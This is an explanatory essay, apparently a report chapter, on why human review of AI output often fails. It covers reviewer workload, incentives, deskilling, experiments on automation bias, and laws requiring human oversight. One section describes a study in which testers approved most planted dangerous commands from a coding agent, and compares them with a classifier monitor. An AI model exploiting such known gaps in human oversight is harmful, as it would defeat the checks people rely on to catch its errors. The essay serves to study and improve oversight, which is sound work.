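Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the general condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the reviewers' available time. The best evidence that quality falls when this condition fails comes from patent offices. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner may spend on each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and the average patent is less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners are presumably no less competent than before, which suggests that the reduced time is the cause.

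Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the workload keeps growing. The office above needs 6.25 reviewers. If it hires twice that many and the workload grows by 30% a year, they will be fully occupied after about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). AI can cause such growth by making it easier to write material that people have to check. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

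Naito describes the condition as a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated. It also applies mainly where anyone can submit. By contrast, a hospital whose doctors check AI diagnoses has roughly as many cases as it has patients, so it can plan its staffing.

### Who pays for a missed error

A reviewer who has enough time may still have little reason to use it. Suppose that a check takes three minutes of her time, worth $3, and catches 90% of errors. If an error that gets through costs her $200 in trouble, the check pays for her when the error rate *e* satisfies

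*e* × 0.9 × $200 > $3

Checking is in the reviewer's own interest only when more than 1.67% of items are wrong. But an error may cost the people affected by it $5,000, and for them the check is worth making when more than 0.067% of items are wrong. When the error rate is between these two figures, a reviewer who follows her own interest stops checking, although the check is still worth making for the people affected.

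More errors can therefore get through when the machine improves. Suppose the office has enough reviewers to check everything. At an error rate of 2%, checking is worth the cost to them, so they catch 18 of the 20 daily errors and two get through. The developer then cuts the error rate to 0.5%. Checking now saves a reviewer 90 cents per item but costs her $3, so she stops, and all five daily errors get through. The office saves $3,000 a day in checking time, but the daily cost to the people affected rises from $10,000 to $25,000.

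Real reviewers don't do this calculation, and many care about more than their own $200. A nurse checks a dose because she doesn't want to hurt the patient. But a reviewer who has found nothing in her last 300 checks has learned that checking is a waste of time. Her employer has usually drawn the same conclusion and raised her quota. Making her liable for the whole $5,000 would close the gap in theory, but it would be unfair if she has 29 seconds per item, and it might lead her to reject everything.

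### Checking a summary

Checking some work takes almost as much effort as doing it. Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds argue this about police forces using language models to summarise evidence and draft reports. Older police software gave an officer a score, such as the probability that two faces match. The officer added information the software lacked, for example that the suspect was in prison at the time, and decided whether the score made sense without redoing the matching.

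A language model that summarises a case file does the analysis itself. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a reviewer can find an error in that analysis only if she already knows the correct analysis or works it out independently. In the first case she did not need the summary, and in the second she has done the work that the model was supposed to save her. They conclude that a police force cannot have both the full saving in work and meaningful oversight, and that a policy promising both is incoherent.

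This argument seems too strong for some errors. If a summary gives a date or a quotation and cites the page it came from, an officer can check it in seconds. The argument is much more convincing for omissions. Suppose one witness in 30 pages of statements mentions a second car, and the summary leaves the car out but is accurate in everything it includes. The officer has no sentence to trace, so she will discover the car only by reading the statements.

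If reading the statements takes 40 minutes and writing the summary takes 20, an officer who checks for omissions still has to read all the statements, so the model saves at most a third of her time. If she only traces the summary's claims back to the statements, she saves far more time but has no chance of noticing that the summary left out the car.

An officer who took the statements herself would notice that the car was missing from the summary. Review can therefore work well when the reviewer has read the material for some other reason, and it is weakest when she relies on the summary because she hasn't read the material. Asking the model to explain its choices doesn't help much. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models gave coherent reasons that did not reflect how they had produced their answers.

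Checking only the important summaries may not work, because an officer may not know which ones are important when she approves them. A summary of a minor incident may later be all that a supervisor reads when deciding whether a child needs protection. The paper by Relins and Birks is a preprint and doesn't measure how often this happens, so its argument rests on reasoning.

Bainbridge described checking a computer that makes better decisions than its operator as "an impossible task". She argued that if a person had to follow the details, the computer would have to use methods and a speed that the person could follow, even if these were less efficient. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Conscientious reviewers can therefore be slower with a machine than without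 one.

### Deskilling

Reviewers who have the time and the will to look for errors can also lose the ability to recognise them through disuse, which is called deskilling. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. This is especially bad because the machine hands over control when something unusual has happened, and the operator then needs more skill than average.

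She expected the problem to grow with each generation. The first people to monitor an automated plant had run it by hand, and the system was "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have had those skills. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted. She may eventually lose the ability to notice a missing clause, which she developed by drafting contracts herself.

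Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an AI system wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The phrase covers two different effects, fatigue and loss of skill. A programmer who has approved requests all afternoon is tired but will probably be fine the next morning, while one who hasn't written code for a year may have lost skills that rest won't restore.

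Evidence for the first effect is good, since fatigue is familiar from many kinds of work, but evidence for the second is still thin. The study that received the most attention is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the video during the examination. The study compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

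The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, about a fifth less often.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their eyes, but the study was observational and the two groups consisted of different patients. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after the software arrived, so tiredness could account for some of the fall in detection. Three months is a surprisingly short time for experts to lose a skill, especially as they were still doing many examinations without help. They may instead have lost a habit of searching, which might come back quickly, but Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether it did.

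Pilots are a useful comparison because they have worked with automation for much longer than people who review AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation step by step. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had expected both manual and cognitive skills to decay. If the pilots are typical, the cognitive skills, which reviewers need, decay faster.

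Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that search engine users only evaluate results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while a plan is still running, and that AI capabilities are changing too fast for people to adjust. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the loss is permanent. Part of their evidence is users' own reports of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well someone reviews. A more informative study would have the same people review AI output with planted errors before and after a year of relying on AI.

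### Does more automation always make recovery worse?

If these mechanisms are general, people should recover less well from failures the more a machine does. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which pooled 18 experiments. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In a benefits office, this is the step from showing a caseworker a risk score to recommending that she suspend the payment.

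In an earlier experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people run a simulated control task at several levels of automation, with occasional failures. People recovered worse from the failures when they no longer carried out the actions themselves. But their situation awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, even though Onnasch and colleagues identified this step as dangerous.

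Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning raised a broader challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Kaber questioned their reading of the evidence. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that Onnasch and colleagues had chosen their 18 studies by reasonable criteria. But they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to a power plant.

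Jamieson and Skraaning have a point, since many laboratory studies test students for an hour or two on a task they have just learned. Nuclear operators work in crews, train regularly in simulators and have instruments that show them the plant itself. They meet most of the conditions for a working check, which plausibly protects them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also criticizes the whole field, arguing that researchers treat the variability of human performance as a defect to control, although few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

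The lumberjack effect is therefore better treated as a common tendency than as a law. Organisations willing to train and equip reviewers as nuclear plants do may be able to avoid it, but this is less likely in an office whose reviewers see only the finished recommendation. Checking also takes time and money, however this dispute is resolved.

### Checking only some items

The reviewer may not need to look at everything, although the arithmetic assumes she does. In the office with 1,000 items a day and 20 errors, suppose she picks 160 items at random and spends three minutes on each. She catches only about three errors, but she has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the errors share a cause, such as a program that misreads German grades, one is enough for the office to fix the program and reprocess the batch. Random sampling is much less useful if the 20 errors have 20 different causes.

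She could also choose the items more cleverly. Suppose that a filter ranks items by risk, and 16 of the 20 errors are among the 160 riskiest. By checking those 160 properly she would catch about 14 errors, or 72% of the total, in the same eight hours. Bainbridge proposed something similar when she gave the constant watching to alarms and left the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. (Whether such arrangements work in practice is a matter for trials.)

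The weakness of this approach is that the filter is another machine that is usually right. The reviewer will never see the four errors that it rates as safe, so omission errors are built into the procedure. If the filter gets worse, she won't be able to tell from her queue. She can protect herself by spending an hour a day checking 20 random items from the 840 that the filter passed. She has only about an 8% chance of finding at least one of the four errors each day, but over 20 working days the chance of finding at least one rises to 82%. That hour will almost always seem wasted, so it is probably the first thing a busy office will cut.

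## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Experimenters can directly measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because they plant the errors themselves or use a system whose answers they have already checked. Several recent experiments use the kinds of AI that people now check at work, and some recruit the professionals who would do the checking.

### One dangerous command per session

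Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs code, and in its manual mode it asks the user to approve its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

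Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Given the sample size, the true rate is plausibly between about 11.5% and 15.7%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Most of the testers probably weren't reading the commands, because the rarity of errors can't explain such a low catch rate. In the signal-detection model, an attentive reviewer catches about 85% of obvious errors even if only one command in 50 is bad, and these commands were clearly dangerous.

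The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many harmless requests. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late in a session, or whether its timing was random. If it wasn't, testers who click quickly may have reached their fiftieth request more often than careful ones, which would explain part of the fall.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces most requests for the user's approval. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 it missed, so adding a tester as a second check would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

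A classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on that comparison, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the classifier or the testers refused harmless commands. The company also had an interest in the result, which it published in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default for many of its customers.

The hired testers had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a command in a test environment wouldn't hurt anyone, which probably lowered the catch rate. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have raised it. A programmer working on a live server might look harder, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to such systems. The exact figure therefore doesn't apply to programmers in general, but 13.6% is so low that even a much more careful group could miss half of the commands.

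### Giving up a right answer

A tester can spot a dangerous command by reading it, but a doctor has to weigh a machine's advice against her own opinion, and she may change a right answer to a wrong one.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system that looks up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

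With the AI's help, the 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The important cases for a human check are the 48 in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (65%). Chanda and colleagues divided these cases by whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support (92%) and in 8 of the 23 where they saw some (35%).

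This does not prove that adding citations made physicians less careful, because CORA attached sources to every answer and how good those sources looked was not randomized. The physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have both approved of its source and switched. The numbers are also small. The confidence interval around the 35% runs from 17% to 53%, and Chanda and colleagues call the estimates imprecise and observational.

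The physicians' habit of trusting supported answers was sensible. CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters saw at least one supporting source, against 66% when they saw none. Physicians who were initially wrong also accepted CORA's correct advice more often when they saw support (77% against 34%). But a source can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and a physician who follows the habit will accept that answer too.

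The experiment had no group that simply thought again without CORA, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from a second look.

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The estimate matters because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, and a sample below that can give a falsely reassuring result. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the share in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people judged the same images with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real program, and about half of them contained substantial errors.

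With the program's help, the average error in the staff's estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Their judgements of whether a sample reached 25% did not improve. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, they switched from a right judgement to the program's wrong one, and in 29 they switched from a wrong judgement to its right one. The difference of nine could easily be chance, but the results show that a program can improve average accuracy without improving the decision that the estimate is for.

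Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. This is a share of all estimates, including those the program got right, so it understates how often people gave in to wrong advice. However, visual estimates vary from one day to the next, and nobody repeated them without the program, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the program.

The countdown did not change the number of these reversals, which was 19 in each condition, but it made them worse. The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Staff with more years of experience relied less on the program. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is not a good sign that the check is working.

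### Reasons that persuade

Besides citing sources, a language model can write a paragraph explaining its recommendation. Regulators and companies often ask for such explanations, hoping they will help the reviewer.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 innovation proposals. One group worked alone, another saw only the AI's recommendation, and a third saw the recommendation with written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely than those who worked alone to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

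People who received the AI's recommendation, with or without written reasons, made better decisions than people who worked alone. The reasons made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. They were most effective when they were persuasively written and coherent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that explanations may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

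iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on the experiment, says that explanations may lead people to worse decisions than a bare recommendation. This goes further than the researchers' own summary, which claims only that quality did not improve. The report also describes evaluators rejecting proposals that a panel of human experts had favoured. If the panel is the standard, a mistake here means a disagreement with other people about which ideas are promising, and nobody yet knows which ideas would have succeeded.

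The experiment is therefore much better evidence about agreement than about errors. But if an explanation makes people agree more without making them choose better, they must be agreeing with more bad advice as well as more good advice.

### Errors that people look at and still miss

The Claude Code testers probably missed the dangerous command because they didn't read it. Other reviewers read carefully but miss errors because they don't know enough to recognise them.

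In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with a number that was the right one "according to the AI", and had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the numbers themselves, without using an AI, and imitated mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, cites the experiment.

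Each participant judged ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, in which four of the suggested numbers were wrong. The participants' success depended heavily on the type of mistake:

| What was wrong with the suggested number | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real number from the table, but for another year or emission category | About 77% |
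| A number that broke the rules for what counts as an emission | 31% |

Participants could have looked up the rules, which were on every screen. They also rejected correct numbers when they didn't understand the rules. One suggestion was correct, but seeing why required knowing that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% judged it correctly.

Overall, they judged about two-thirds of the numbers correctly. Someone who rejected every number without looking would have got 57%.

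The participants don't seem to have been careless. They spent about 55 seconds on each table, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth made no measurable difference. The bonus may have been too small, but it's plausible that people were already trying and the rules were too hard. Trying harder also wouldn't have helped the admissions officer who thought a German 1.3 was a poor mark.

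Half of the participants had to type in the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through, as expected if reviewers take their own effort into account. But they also rejected fewer correct numbers, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappears in a statistical model that accounts for who the participants were. Whether the extra work was harmful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a benefits office, where a missed error can wrongly stop someone's payments, letting more errors through to avoid some false alarms would do more harm than good.

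Beck and colleagues had also asked some participants a week earlier for their opinions of AI and automation. Sceptics judged the numbers more accurately than enthusiasts, mainly because they let fewer wrong ones through. Attitude to AI predicted accuracy better than age or sex did. This is weak support for hiring sceptics as reviewers, because fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey and the researchers could not assign people their opinions. Showing participants three wrong suggestions in a row at the start, which might have made them more sceptical, did not change how they judged the remaining seven.

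### Editing a draft and leaving the mistake in

In the experiments so far, the reviewer accepted or rejected something. Many people who use language models instead receive a draft and edit it. In American primary care, doctors answer large numbers of patient messages through online portals, and some clinics now supply AI-written replies for the doctor to edit and send.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 missed each error. Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the range as 13 to 15, so only 25% to 35% of the physicians caught each error. Three-quarters of the physicians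 considered the drafts safe.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since 65% to 75% went out with the error, physicians must have edited a sizeable share of the drafts without correcting the mistake. Those edits would count towards an override rate, and a clinic that treated edits as proof of careful reading would be wrong about these messages.

Starting from a draft may be part of the reason people miss a machine's mistakes. *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes an earlier study by the group in which physicians edited replies written by GPT-4, an older model. The edited replies resembled the AI's drafts more than they resembled replies the physicians wrote themselves. The physicians judged 58.3% of the drafts fit to send without changes. The researchers found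 that 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, most often because the draft did not tell the patient to seek care urgently.

Reports from working clinics are more encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those before sending. Doctors who write the reply themselves avoid the draft's errors. But low use and heavy editing don't show how many mistakes survived, as the experiment by Biro and colleagues demonstrates. Clinicians may also use more drafts and edit them less if the drafts improve.

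### When people and machines do better together

In their 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but reliable difference.

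The average combines cases with very different results. When people were better than the AI on their own, the pair tended to beat both. In an experiment on classifying bird pictures, people got 81% right and the AI 73%, and together they got 90%. When the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right and the AI 73%, but together they got 69%.

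Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Human-AI pairs did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images, although relatively few of the experiments covered creative tasks.

In the CORA study, physicians working alone answered 70.8% of questions correctly, while CORA answered about 86% of the eligible questions correctly. Physicians who used CORA did not score higher than it did, and letting CORA answer alone would have been more accurate.

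This is a strong argument against adding a human reviewer to every decision. But an average counts every mistake the same, so a reviewer who wrongly changes five trivial answers and stops one fatal dose lowers the accuracy and is still worth having. In most of the pooled experiments, people made decisions with advice, so the results are weaker evidence about reviewers who only sign off. The machines in the experiments also date from 2023 or earlier. AI has since become better than people at more tasks, which by the logic of the meta-analysis leaves fewer tasks where adding a person raises the accuracy.

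### Experts doing their own kind of work

Many experiments on automation bias use students or online workers, who have no particular reason to care whether a stranger's loan gets approved. If this indifference were the main cause of the bias, staff in a hospital or tax office would be less prone to it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Of those that found it, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. Two used experts on work that wasn't their own, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks from their own field and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

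These groups add up to ten studies with bias, not nine, but the error hardly affects the pattern. Every study that tested experts on their own kind of work found weak bias or none.

The pattern is suggestive, and it matches the results for the nuclear operators, who showed no trade-off between automation and recovery. But there are very few studies. Experts are hard to recruit, so studies of them are usually small and can easily miss a moderate effect. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and probably makes anyone rely more on the machine. So the difference may come from the tasks as much as from the people.

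The newer medical experiments give the claim mixed support. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not it was correct, and concluded that automation bias was not the main influence on their judgement. The dermatology physicians did not trust advice blindly either, and kept about two-thirds of their right answers when the advice was wrong. But when Biro and colleagues had practising doctors answer the kind of message they handle every day, most of the doctors missed any given error.

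One possible reason is that the pathologists and dermatology physicians had formed an opinion before they saw the machine's. Researchers have also tried this order as a remedy. The doctors with the drafts had nothing to compare them with unless they stopped to think about what they would have written. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure of this explanation.

### What a laboratory cannot show

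Every experiment differs from an office in ways that raise or lower its results. The direction of each effect is usually clear, but its size is mostly guesswork.

Experimenters plant errors at a much higher rate than errors occur in real use, because relying on natural errors would require far more participants. This raises the catch rate. The signal-detection model gives a rough estimate of the increase for a reviewer who knows how common errors are and is moderately good at telling wrong items from right ones (*d* = 2).

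| Setting | Share of items that are wrong | Errors she would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The scored tables in Beck and colleagues | 57% | 87% |
| The patient messages in Biro and colleagues | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-4 drafts that could harm a patient | 7% | 39% |
| An imaginary office with one error in 100 items | 1% | 10% |

Real participants don't know the error rate in advance and may not learn it in a short test. The three wrong suggestions at the start of the emissions experiment had no effect on later answers, so the push is probably weaker in a ten-item test than the table implies. In a job that lasts for years, people have plenty of time to learn that errors are rare.

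Rare errors also give people less reason to check. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes theoretical work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating reviewers will become harder and more expensive as AI fails less often. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick on an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters judge 44 job applications. By Mollick's account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one. This account comes from a popular book, so it deserves less weight than the experiments above, but it fits the theory. Anthropic's result fits too, since its testers met only one dangerous command each and had the lowest catch rate of all.

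Low stakes push down the catch rate in experiments, where nobody loses a benefit payment or a server when a participant misses an error. A doctor who could harm a patient will probably read more slowly than one answering invented messages, and this may be the best reason to hope that real checks work better than experimental ones. But higher stakes don't always produce more checking. Employees also have quotas and managers who dislike delays, which most participants don't have. Experiments that leave out these pressures make reviewers look better than they are at work.

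Participants also know they are being watched, which raises the catch rate. Some experiments even force them to look at the evidence. In the dermatology experiment, physicians had to rate every source before they could continue, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences for them. There, 65% resisted wrong advice, but the share may be lower in a clinic, where a busy doctor can skip the sources.

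The short sessions also raise the catch rate, because half an hour leaves little time for boredom and habit to develop and none for deskilling. Chanda and colleagues planned for 20 to 30 minutes, and the participants in Beck and colleagues saw ten tables. If the Claude Code testers really did fall from 17% to 5% within one session, the first half hour is a poor guide to how people check after months of use.

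But reviewers can learn more about a program's weaknesses over a long job than in a short session. Chanda and colleagues never told the physicians whether CORA's answers were correct, so the physicians had no chance to learn where it failed. An admissions officer who works with the same program for a year may learn that it misreads German marks and check those files first, which would raise her catch rate above what a laboratory experiment would measure. She can only learn this if somebody tells her when a decision turns out to be wrong.

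## What the law asks of human reviewers and what official records show

Many laws now require officials, doctors and managers to take part in automated decisions. Official records sometimes show how long these reviewers took and how often they disagreed with the machine, so we can compare their legal duty with what they did.

### The word "solely"

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A lender may still automate its decisions if the applicant explicitly consents or the contract makes it necessary, but it must then let a rejected applicant ask for a person to step in, give their side and contest the decision. National laws can allow further exceptions.

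Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can argue that it doesn't apply if an employee approves every refusal that a program proposes. In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot escape the rule by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and someone who routinely applies the program's results doesn't count.

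An appeal court in Amsterdam reasoned similarly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to the protections for automated decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed only general information and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could refer the applicant to the lender, and the lender could reply that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

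The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The override rate can therefore be legal evidence. An applicant is entitled to the safeguards even if the score is right, so it matters less here that a low rate may simply mean the scores are good.

The Court of Justice strengthened the safeguards in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that giving her a formula would not be enough. Such explanations could improve error-checking more than another reviewer's signature would, because the customer knows her own income and debts better than any reviewer.

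### A law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act requires human reviewers for high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, and regulates the reviewers' working conditions. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes how the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law named a cognitive bias, and the drafting history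 doesn't explain why the Act names only this one.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act places the duty about automation bias on the provider alone, but both the provider and the deployer influence the problem. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer decides how many files a person must review each day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because "necessary competence" in Article 26 plausibly includes knowing about the bias.

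A provider might try to comply with Article 14 by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded long before the Act that instructions don't prevent automation bias, so the paragraph would probably change little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it wouldn't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. They also warn that a provider worried about its liability could design a system that encourages reviewers to doubt everything, and people would then lose out when reviewers overturned correct decisions in their favour.

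Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act sets no minimum number of reviewers for most high-risk systems, and it doesn't say how many files a person can oversee.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, nobody can know how strictly courts will read "effectively".

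### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling (automated assessment of a person's traits or behaviour), and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act makes it clearer than the EU text does that a token human signature is not enough, but it also lets organisations make solely automated decisions in many more situations, if people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

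California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers who use software to fire or discipline people. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called it the first such law in the United States. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill of the same name in October 2025 because he considered its rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

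California's new Act takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that its main duties apply when an employer relies "primarily" on the software's output. A person must then corroborate the output. If the reviewer can't, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a notice that a human corroborated the decision, and can ask for a description of the personal data the software used.

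Summaries of the law differ on what the reviewer must look at. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that she must bring her own evidence, and PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* gives performance reviews as an example. But according to the National Law Review, she can use either other material, such as witness interviews, or the information underlying the output. The difference matters if, for example, a program flags a warehouse worker for low productivity because a scanner failed to log half of his parcels. The underlying information would confirm the flag, but a colleague's statement or a look at the shelves would not.

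An earlier draft was stricter. A California Legislature analysis of that draft describes an "independent investigation" by the reviewer, who could draw on personnel files, work samples, peer reviews and interviews. The word "primarily" may also let an employer avoid the rule by claiming that the software was only one factor among several.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires of a person |
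|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is based solely on automated processing and has serious effects | Step in when the affected person asks |
| UK Act of 2025 | There is no meaningful human involvement in such a decision | Step in when the affected person asks |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system is high-risk | Oversee it, with the competence, training and authority to override it |
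| California's No Robo Bosses Act | An employer relies primarily on software to fire or discipline someone | Corroborate the output or drop it |

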